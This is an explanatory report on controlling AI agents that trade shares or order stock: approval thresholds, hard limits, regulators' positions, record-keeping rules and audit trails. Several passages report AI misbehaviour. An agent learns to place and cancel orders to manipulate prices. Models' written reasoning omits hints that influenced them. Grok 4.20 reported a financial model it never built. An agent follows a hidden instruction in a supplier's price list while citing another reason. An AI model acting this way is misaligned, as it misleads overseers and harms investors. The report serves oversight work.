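FINRA has suggested that brokers consider human-in-the-loop procedures for agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, seems to disagree. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June, she said that having "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was probably not realistic (Breeden, 2026).

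Press reports linked her remark to the speed of trading, but she was speaking about both trading and shopping by AI agents. She objected to requiring approval for *all* their actions, which FINRA does not suggest either. The disagreement is about which actions need approval, and arithmetic can partly settle it.

Suppose a desk handles 2,000 parent orders a day, each split into 130 child orders, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one order:

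| What a person approves | Approvals a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every child order | 260,000 | 2,167 hours, or about 271 people |
| Every parent order | 2,000 | 16.7 hours, or just over two people |
| The largest 5 percent of parent orders | 100 | 50 minutes |

Breeden is right about child orders, but a reviewer can feasibly approve the largest parent orders.

An approval threshold for single orders fails if the agent sends many small ones. A better trigger counts everything since the last approval. If *U* is the total value of the orders the agent has sent since then, *v* is the value of the next order and *A* is the limit, the agent must stop and ask when

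$$U + v > A$$

With a limit of $50,000 and orders of $8,000, the agent can send six orders, worth $48,000, but needs approval for the seventh. Approval resets the running total, *U*, to zero. The software has to add sales to purchases, not subtract them, because an agent that keeps buying and selling the same share would otherwise never reach the limit.

Waiting for approval can be dangerous. In a falling market, many agents may request approval at once, and the price may change before a person approves the order. The firm could let agents cancel their open orders without approval, and could reject any new order that nobody approves within a minute. But that time limit would also block sales needed to reduce risk if nobody approved them in time, so the firm would have to decide in advance which sales may go ahead without approval.

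In a letter to the FSB about its draft, GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms, asked it to avoid wording that could require human oversight in all circumstances. For low-risk uses, GFMA would rather firms use automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models than manual reviews that add no value.

GFMA's members would have to pay the reviewers, so they have a reason to want fewer of them. Their argument is still sound for low-risk tasks. A person who has clicked through 500 harmless summaries may click through the next item even if it is a payment. The FSB had made a related point in its draft, which listed the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as one of the misconceptions that weaken oversight.

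One case study in the draft shows where a person can be useful. An AI agent at a large bank looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day, but staff approve only the new rules, before they take effect. The bank says the agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20 percent in six months, but there was no comparison group, and fraud may have changed for other reasons. A trading firm could similarly have a person approve an agent's strategy and limits each morning and leave individual orders to software. How useful that approval was would depend on how well the limits were set.

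### Alternatives to approval

Breeden raised several other possibilities. Besides a market-wide kill switch, she suggested that agents' goals could include public policy objectives. An agent that cares only about profit will sell as fast as it can if speed pays. A firm could instead give it a score such as

$$\text{score} = \text{profit} - k \times \text{price impact}$$

Suppose selling everything at once earns $50,000 more than selling over the day but pushes the price down by an extra 3 percent. With a penalty *k* of $20,000 per percent, the fast sale scores $10,000 lower than the slow one, so the agent should sell slowly.

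A goal of this kind can supplement a hard limit but can't replace it. It would help with an agent that pursues its goal competently, but it wouldn't stop one that misreads the order or believes a fake headline. The agent might also find a way to move prices that the formula doesn't measure. Finally, the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the profit, and a firm has little incentive to ensure this when other investors bear the cost.

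The Bank of England is also using simulations, with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which features of agents make them act alike. It told Parliament in April that it would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). If shared prompts turn out to matter more than shared models, for instance, regulators would know to ask firms about their prompts, but they would still need data on the agents that real investors use.

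Breeden's last suggestion was better accountability, but it came without details. FMSB is more specific and recommends that each agent have an owner for its code and a business owner who supervises how the firm uses it and what risks it takes. Both owners need alerts and the means to intervene. Naming them makes it harder for a team to assume that somebody else is watching, but it helps during an incident only if the owner or a deputy is on duty and may stop the agent without asking permission.

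The most dependable protections in the FMSB review are limits on price, size and position, which are older than any of these ideas. They sit outside the AI and check its orders before they reach the market. They also suit firms that use several AI suppliers, because a limit at the firm's own gateway works the same way whichever model produced the order. GFMA complains that each supplier has its own safety controls and logs, which a firm can't carry over to another supplier's model.

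FMSB is less concerned about current AI use in trading than the evidence justifies. Its review, based on discussions with its members, concludes that AI in trading isn't fully autonomous and that generative AI isn't known to place trades directly. The FSB's draft and Breeden's speech described similarly limited use, but both cited this review, so they don't independently confirm its findings. The review also covered only wholesale markets. Three months after FMSB published it, Robinhood opened accounts to AI agents that place orders for private investors.

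FMSB examines a more autonomous case, in which two firms trade corporate bonds using agents that learn from their own results. Both agents might withdraw from the market at the same moment. One might also learn to place large orders and quickly cancel them because this helps its other orders fill, even though nobody designed it to manipulate prices. A size limit may not catch this, since each order can be within the limit, so the firm needs software that looks for patterns across orders and cancellations.

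### Rotas, customs forms and lorry drivers

No rule like the Market Access Rule requires a shop to limit the size of its inventory orders. The EU AI Act doesn't require such limits either. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not trading shares, ordering inventory or setting the price of goods.

The list does include software that allocates work on the basis of people's behaviour or personal traits. In a European warehouse, a program that moves any three workers from a quiet area to a busy one might fall outside this category. A program that considers workers' size and age, which the Amazon manager asked about, would probably fall inside it. Using such traits to make a rota more accurate could therefore bring more legal duties.

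For purchases, a firm relies mainly on its own approval limits and its contracts. The limits need to take effect before an order goes out, because the order may bind the firm. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, two companies' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A buyer that wants time to correct its software's mistakes can negotiate a right to cancel within 24 hours, though the supplier may charge for it.

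Companies with shares on a US exchange must also keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation, and managers must assess their controls over financial reporting every year. An agent with no purchasing limit would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Accounting rules also expose some bad purchases, but only after the company has made them. If a shop pays $10,000 for candles and later expects to get only $4,000 for them, it has to reduce their value in its accounts by $6,000.

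Customs law is stricter about individual decisions. A US importer must use reasonable care when it declares what goods are, what they are worth and which tariff code applies. The importer, not the software company, remains responsible for this when it buys software to choose the code. If an AI agent applies a 3 percent tariff to a $200,000 shipment when the correct rate is 10 percent, the importer underpays by $14,000. If customs officials find negligence, the importer can face a penalty of up to $28,000, twice the underpayment, on top of the missing duty.

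An agent that has learned the wrong tariff code will probably use it again. After 50 such shipments, the importer would have underpaid by $700,000. Nobody in the warehouse would have noticed the error, because the goods would have arrived on time. US authorities can pursue a negligent error for five years. The firm could have a customs specialist approve the code the first time the agent imports a product, then lock it. Later shipments would need approval only if the product or the tariff changed.

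Some limits in logistics are as firm as any in trading. An EU lorry driver may normally drive for up to nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week. Under EU law, businesses that book transport are also expected to agree schedules that respect those limits. A planning agent that finds a cheaper route with 11 hours of driving in a day has produced an illegal plan, even if the driver accepts it. A programmer can enter the maximum as a fixed number, unlike the right size for a stock order.

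### Who bears the loss

The lighter rules for stock orders make sense if the firm that makes the mistake pays for it. A firm has a reason to buy a control when the control reduces its own expected loss by more than it costs. It has no such reason to count losses that fall on other people. If a control costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of an error by *p*, the firm gains from it when

$$p\,L_{\text{firm}} > c$$

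but people as a whole gain from it when

$$p\,(L_{\text{firm}} + L_{\text{others}}) > c$$

Here are two invented firms, each considering a control that costs $50,000 a year and lowers the chance of a serious error by one percentage point:

| | Broker | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's loss from an error | $4 million | $4 million |
| Other people's loss | $6 million | $200,000 |
| Firm's expected saving | $40,000 | $40,000 |
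| Everyone's expected saving | $100,000 | $42,000 |

Neither firm would buy the control voluntarily. A law requiring it would prevent more harm than it costs at the broker but would waste money at the warehouse.

The losses an erroneous order causes other investors are hard to measure. If the order pushes a price down, an investor who sells at that moment loses but the buyer gains, so counting only the sellers' losses exaggerates the damage. The error can still do harm overall, because people who can't trust prices may stop trading or demand a better price.

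Speed is another reason for the difference, since a buyer usually has more time than a trading desk to catch an error. This isn't true of every tool outside finance. In 2014, a repricing fault caused goods to sell for a penny within an hour, and some had shipped before the sellers could react.

The repricing case is also more like the broker's than the warehouse's. One company's software set prices for many independent sellers, who bore the losses on the goods that shipped and so had more to lose from each bad price than the software company did. There is a reasonable argument for requiring suppliers of shared pricing tools to provide a price floor that is on by default. It would cost little, and sellers could still lower it to clear old stock.

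The case for regulating each shop's inventory orders is much weaker. A shop that orders too much mostly harms itself, and a legal maximum order size would have to suit both a village store and a national chain. Medicines may be an exception, because if a hospital's AI agent orders too little, patients are harmed before the hospital loses money.

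## Audit trails: reconstructing what an automated tool did

After a bad order, investigators need to find out what someone asked for, what data the tool had, what it did with that data and which limit checks ran. They also need to know who approved the order and what that person saw on the screen. This information is usually spread across several systems, and some of it is lost unless the firm saves it at the time.

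Regulators could follow Citigroup's error almost second by second from the bank's records, but JPMorgan's task force never learned when the wrong divisor was entered in that bank's spreadsheet.

### What brokers have to keep

The main US text is the SEC's Rule 17a-4, which appears in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. In the EU, the trading laws known as MiFID II and MiFIR set the periods:

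| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| US: daily records of trades, customers' account ledgers | Six years |
| US: order tickets, business communications and approvals of them | Three years |
| US: compliance and supervision manuals | Three years after the broker stops using them |
| US: reports that look for unusual activity in customers' accounts | 18 months |
| EU: data on all orders and transactions | Five years |
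| EU: recorded calls and electronic messages about orders | Five years, or seven if the regulator asks |

For the six-year and three-year US records, the first two years' worth must be easy to get at.

Until January 2023, SEC rules required US brokers that stored records electronically to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Amendments then gave brokers the alternative of using a system that lets staff change records but logs every change and deletion, with its date and time and, where applicable, the person who made it. The log must also allow someone to re-create the original record.

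If a trader corrects an order's price limit from $50.50 to $50.05, unalterable storage keeps the original record and adds the correction as a second one. The audit-trail option changes the original record to $50.05 and saves the old price in a log. An investigator can recover $50.50 either way, but neither option can recover information that never reached the storage system.

A broker also stays responsible for its records when another company stores them. This matters for AI agents because the conversation with the model may exist only on the AI supplier's servers. If the supplier deletes it after 30 days and the broker had to keep it for three years, the broker is still responsible for the missing record, whatever its contract with the supplier says.

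### Is a prompt a record?

Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep communications "relating to its business as such", wording that predates language models. Neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided by July 2026 whether the rule covers prompts and outputs, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026). The paper also cites a survey in which 51 percent of banks were already piloting AI agents.

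*AI Prompts and Responses*, by the lawyers Diamond and Sheridan, gives arguments for and against treating a prompt as a communication. A prompt may be a command to a machine, like a search query or a spreadsheet formula, which nobody would call a communication. But it goes to an outside company whose staff may sometimes read it, and FINRA already holds firms responsible for what their chatbots tell the public. Prompts can also show how a firm reached a decision, which is why examiners want records.

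The main example is a compliance officer who asks ChatGPT to draft a procedure. A broker could argue that this request isn't part of its business "as such", but a firm that made a similar argument about text messages on compliance lost in a US court in February 2026. The argument is weaker still for a trading agent, since an instruction to buy shares is plainly about the broker's business. If a customer types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", that message is an order, and the broker has to record its terms however it arrives. The main uncertainty is whether the broker must also record the agent's intermediate steps, such as its searches and notes to itself.

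FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version they used and when. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC had a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test on its agenda for October.

US securities firms want to keep fewer records. Their trade body, SIFMA, argues in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) that the current rules on communications cause "massive over-retention" and extraordinary costs. Its evidence comes from small, informal surveys of firms that pay those costs. Still, the volume of records is a fair concern with agents. If Robinhood's agents make 30 million requests a day and each takes 20 kilobytes to log, the logs would take up 600 gigabytes a day, or about 660 terabytes over three years. A broker could keep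 everything that led to an order and discard routine price checks sooner, provided it can tell which price checks an order depended on.

### Clocks that agree

Investigators often have to put events from different firms in order, so EU law also sets standards for clocks. For the first version of the standard, ESMA proposed that trading systems' clocks stay within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), according to WatersTechnology's *ESMA’s ‘Final Countdown’ to MiFID 2 Targets Time Synch, Data Disaggregation*. Firms now have to take their tolerances from Delegated Regulation 2025/1155, which replaced that version from 2 March 2026 (A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*).

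If two clocks may be wrong by up to *δ₁* and *δ₂*, their timestamps prove that one event came before the other only when

$$t_2 - t_1 > \delta_1 + \delta_2$$

If two events are timestamped by different clocks, each accurate to 100 microseconds, the timestamps must differ by more than 200 microseconds to establish which event came first. An office laptop's clock may be wrong by a minute, and the trading rules may not cover the laptop if it only holds a spreadsheet. An agent's log should therefore include the workbook's version number, which gives the order of versions without relying on any clock.

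In the US, a shared database called the Consolidated Audit Trail tracks orders across brokers and exchanges. On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed taking over the database from the exchanges and the industry's self-regulators while still requiring substantially the same data. The database will remain useful for tracing an order through the market, but it doesn't include the workbook or prompt that the order came from.

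### One order, from workbook to fill

EU transaction reports have a field identifying the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. The field does not record what information an algorithm read before deciding, so a firm that uses an AI agent needs to keep a fuller record of its own.

Suppose a $40 million fund wants 3 percent of its money in a fictional company, Alder. A workbook calculates how many shares to buy, and an agent reads the result and prepares the order. A complete record could look like this:

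| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| File | Rebalancing workbook, version 14, saved by an analyst at 09:12:40 |
| Cell values | Fund $40,000,000; target 3%; price $50.00; shares held 18,000, as of 16:00 yesterday; result 6,000 |
| Instruction | Portfolio manager, 09:15:02: "Bring Alder to its target weight. Pay no more than $50.50." |
| Model | Exact model version, settings, standing instructions version 7 |
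| Tool calls | 09:15:09 read the result, 6,000; 09:15:11 requested the market price, $50.10; 09:15:14 proposed the order |
| Limit results | Value $303,000, limit $1 million, passed; position 24,000 shares, limit 40,000, passed |
| Approval | Trader's name, 09:16:20, with a copy of the screen |
| Order number | P-1047, also on every child order |
| Fill | 6,000 shares at an average of $50.12, complete at 10:41:07 |

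The workbook's formula divides the target amount by the price and subtracts the shares the fund already has:

$$\frac{40{,}000{,}000 \times 0.03}{50} - 18{,}000 = 6{,}000$$

The order number links the rows. Each system has its own log, and without a shared number an investigator has to match entries by time and quantity, which is difficult when a desk sends several similar orders in the same minute. The number should also stay with the shares after the trade. Otherwise, the fund could end up with a mixed account like Knight's, which hid where its positions came from.

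### The same order with two fields missing

The next day, the fund discovers that it had already owned 23,400 shares of Alder. It had bought 5,400 of them the previous afternoon, after the workbook's holdings data last updated. The order should have been for 600 shares. With the full record, the fund can explain the error in minutes, because the cell values include a holding of 18,000 shares timestamped the previous day.

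Without a record of the cell values, the firm still has version 14 of the file, but the cell for shares held draws on a live feed. When an investigator opens the file, it shows the 29,400 shares the fund owns after the trade, and at a price of $50 the formula returns a recommendation to sell 5,400. The logged tool calls show that the agent read 6,000, but several combinations of inputs give that number. It could have come from a stale holding of 18,000 at $50, or from the correct holding of 23,400 with a wrong price of $40.82. The firm might therefore repair the data on holdings when the price feed was at fault, or the reverse.

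Then take away the copy of the approval screen. The log still has the trader's name and the time of the click:

| Question | Full record | Without the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the workbook correctly? | Yes | Yes |
| Why did the workbook give 6,000? | Out-of-date holding | Unknown |
| Did the limits run? | Yes, and the order passed | Yes, and the order passed |
| Who approved the order? | The trader | The trader |
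| Could the trader have spotted the error? | Depends on whether the screen showed the holding and its date | Unknown |

An audit trail should include a copy of what the trader's screen showed, so that reviewers can judge whether she could have caught the error. If the screen showed "18,000 held, as of 16:00 yesterday", a trader who remembered a later purchase had a chance to object. If it showed only the new order, she had almost no chance, and the firm should redesign the screen instead of retraining her. A screenshot is the easiest copy to take. Saving the displayed values and the screen's software version takes less space, but the firm must then be able to run that version years later.

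### Linked hashes

Staff who fear blame for a loss may be tempted to edit a log. Linked hashes make later edits visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. With the common SHA-256 method it has 64 characters, and changing a single digit of the data gives a completely different code. In a linked log, the hash of each entry, *rₙ*, also covers the previous entry's hash:

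$$h_n = H(r_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

where *H* is the hash method and the two bars mean that the program joins the two pieces of data together.

If someone changes 6,000 to 600 in entry 5, the entry no longer matches its hash. Replacing that hash causes a mismatch in entry 6, and so on to the end of the log. This doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole log, because a computer can recalculate every hash in seconds. The firm therefore has to give the latest hash to someone else, such as its auditor, say once an hour. Changing any entry made before the last handover would then produce a mismatch with the auditor's copy.

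The hashes prove only that nobody has changed the entries since that handover. An entry could already have been wrong when the system wrote it, since an out-of-date holding of 18,000 gets as valid a hash as a correct one. The log could also be missing events. If an agent can place orders through a second connection that has no logging, the chain of hashes will be intact but won't include those orders.

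A firm needs an independent record to find events missing from its own log. Each evening it can compare the log with the broker's list of fills and investigate any fill without a matching entry. This catches unlogged trades, but not an unlogged web search that influenced a trade, because no outsider keeps a list of those searches for the firm. The firm can close that gap by making a single logged gateway the agent's only route to other systems.

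Hashes don't replace stored copies of log entries. A mismatched hash shows that an entry has changed, but it can't be used to recover the original, and the audit-trail option in SEC Rule 17a-4 requires that the original can be recreated.

### Running the model again

Rerunning an AI agent may not reproduce its decision, as the repeated Beer Game runs showed. Most language models choose their words partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero reduces the variation but often doesn't remove it, because servers handle requests in batches and the size of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the calculations. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with randomness at zero and got 80 different answers. It also showed that rewriting the calculations could make all 1,000 answers identical, but a firm that rents a model usually can't make that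 change itself.

The supplier may also have withdrawn the model version, and a web page the agent read may no longer exist. Rule 17a-4 already deals with a milder form of this problem. If a broker can't reproduce an old report on unusual account activity because it has changed its computer system, it must be able to produce the parameters it used at the time. The equivalent for an agent would be to save the model version, settings, instructions and every input when it makes a decision.

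A firm can still replay everything except the model by putting the model's saved answer, such as "buy 6,000", through the same limits with the same settings. Those parts follow fixed rules, so the replay should give exactly the original result. If it doesn't, either the log or the firm's understanding of its limits is wrong.

Rerunning the model is more useful for measuring tendencies. Suppose an agent sold a holding after reading a headline, and the firm wants to know whether the headline caused the sale. It runs the saved inputs 500 times with the headline and 500 times without it. If the agent sells in 40 percent of the first group (*p₁*) and 2 percent of the second (*p₀*), the share of sales that depended on the headline is at least

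$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.40 - 0.02}{0.40} = 95\%$$

because out of every 40 sales, only about two would have happened anyway. This is strong evidence about the agent's behaviour in general, though it can't prove that the original sale was one of the 95 percent. It also requires the original model version, or the test measures a different agent.

### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this record can omit things that influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an accurate explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. Claude's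 explanations were longer on average when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated this kind of test later that year with more complicated hints. When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. The two results are consistent because a model can follow a simple cue without writing anything about it, but needs written steps for a long calculation. On this evidence, an agent's text is a better guide to how it calculated a quantity than to why it trusted one headline over another. Both tests used models from 2025, and neither involved trading or ordering stock.

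An agent's account of its work may not match what it did. Grok 4.20, for example, reported a complete financial model that it hadn't built. A firm therefore can't substitute an agent's summary for the log of its actions.

An explanation the agent writes afterwards is weaker still. If a manager asks, "Why did you buy 6,000 shares?", the model composes a new answer from whatever is in the conversation. It may give the most plausible reason for such an order, as an outsider would. Some suppliers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model, and that summary can leave something out.

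Reasoning that the firm logged before the order proves that the model produced those words at that time, and so that anyone who read them could have seen any misreading they contained. An investigator can also check its claims, for example by comparing a stated holding of 18,000 shares with the cell values. But the reasoning can't prove that the stated reason drove the decision, or that nothing else did. An agent that read a hidden instruction in a supplier's price list might give "strong seasonal demand" as its reason for a large order, so reasoning that doesn't mention the price list wouldn't clear the supplier.

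### Purchase orders, receipts and telephone calls

No law like Rule 17a-4 covers a shop's stock orders in general, though US importers must usually keep their customs records for five years. Most of the evidence comes from purchasing software, which typically logs each change to a purchase order with the old value, the new value, the time and the user. If an agent placed the order, the user listed may be a shared account such as "AGENT01". The firm then needs the agent's own log to find out whose instruction the agent was following.

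A goods receipt shows what warehouse staff counted and when they entered the count, which may not be when the goods arrived. If 80 crates arrive at 5pm on Friday and someone enters them at 9am on Monday, an investigator who looks only at the entry time will think the agent had no reason to expect the crates to be in the building over the weekend. The receipt should include both the arrival time and the entry time, as well as the unit, since "80" could mean crates or bottles.

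Changes by e-mail or telephone are the hardest to trace. Suppose a reorder tool orders 100 crates, and a buyer phones the supplier to cut the order to 60. The supplier sends 60, but the purchase order still says 100, so the three-way match reports a shortage. A year later, the documents seem to show that the supplier failed to deliver 40 crates, and the only record of the change is what the two people remember of the call. An e-mail would at least have left a date and a sender, though probably in one person's mailbox and without the order number.

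The missing record also makes the tool's next decision wrong. Say the shop has 30 crates on the shelf and wants an inventory position of 150. With 60 crates actually on the way, its position is 90 and it should order another 60. But the software counts 100 on the way, so it calculates a position of 130 and orders only 20. The shop will run short, even though the log will show that the tool followed its rule correctly.

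The buyer can prevent this by entering the change as an amendment to the purchase order, with the supplier's name and the time of the call, and having the supplier confirm it in writing. Entering the amendment should take only one screen, because buyers in a hurry will skip it if it takes ten. The software can also catch changes that people forget to enter by comparing the order with the supplier's confirmation or dispatch notice. If either lists 60 crates against an order for 100, the software can prompt the buyer to explain the difference before it places the next order.
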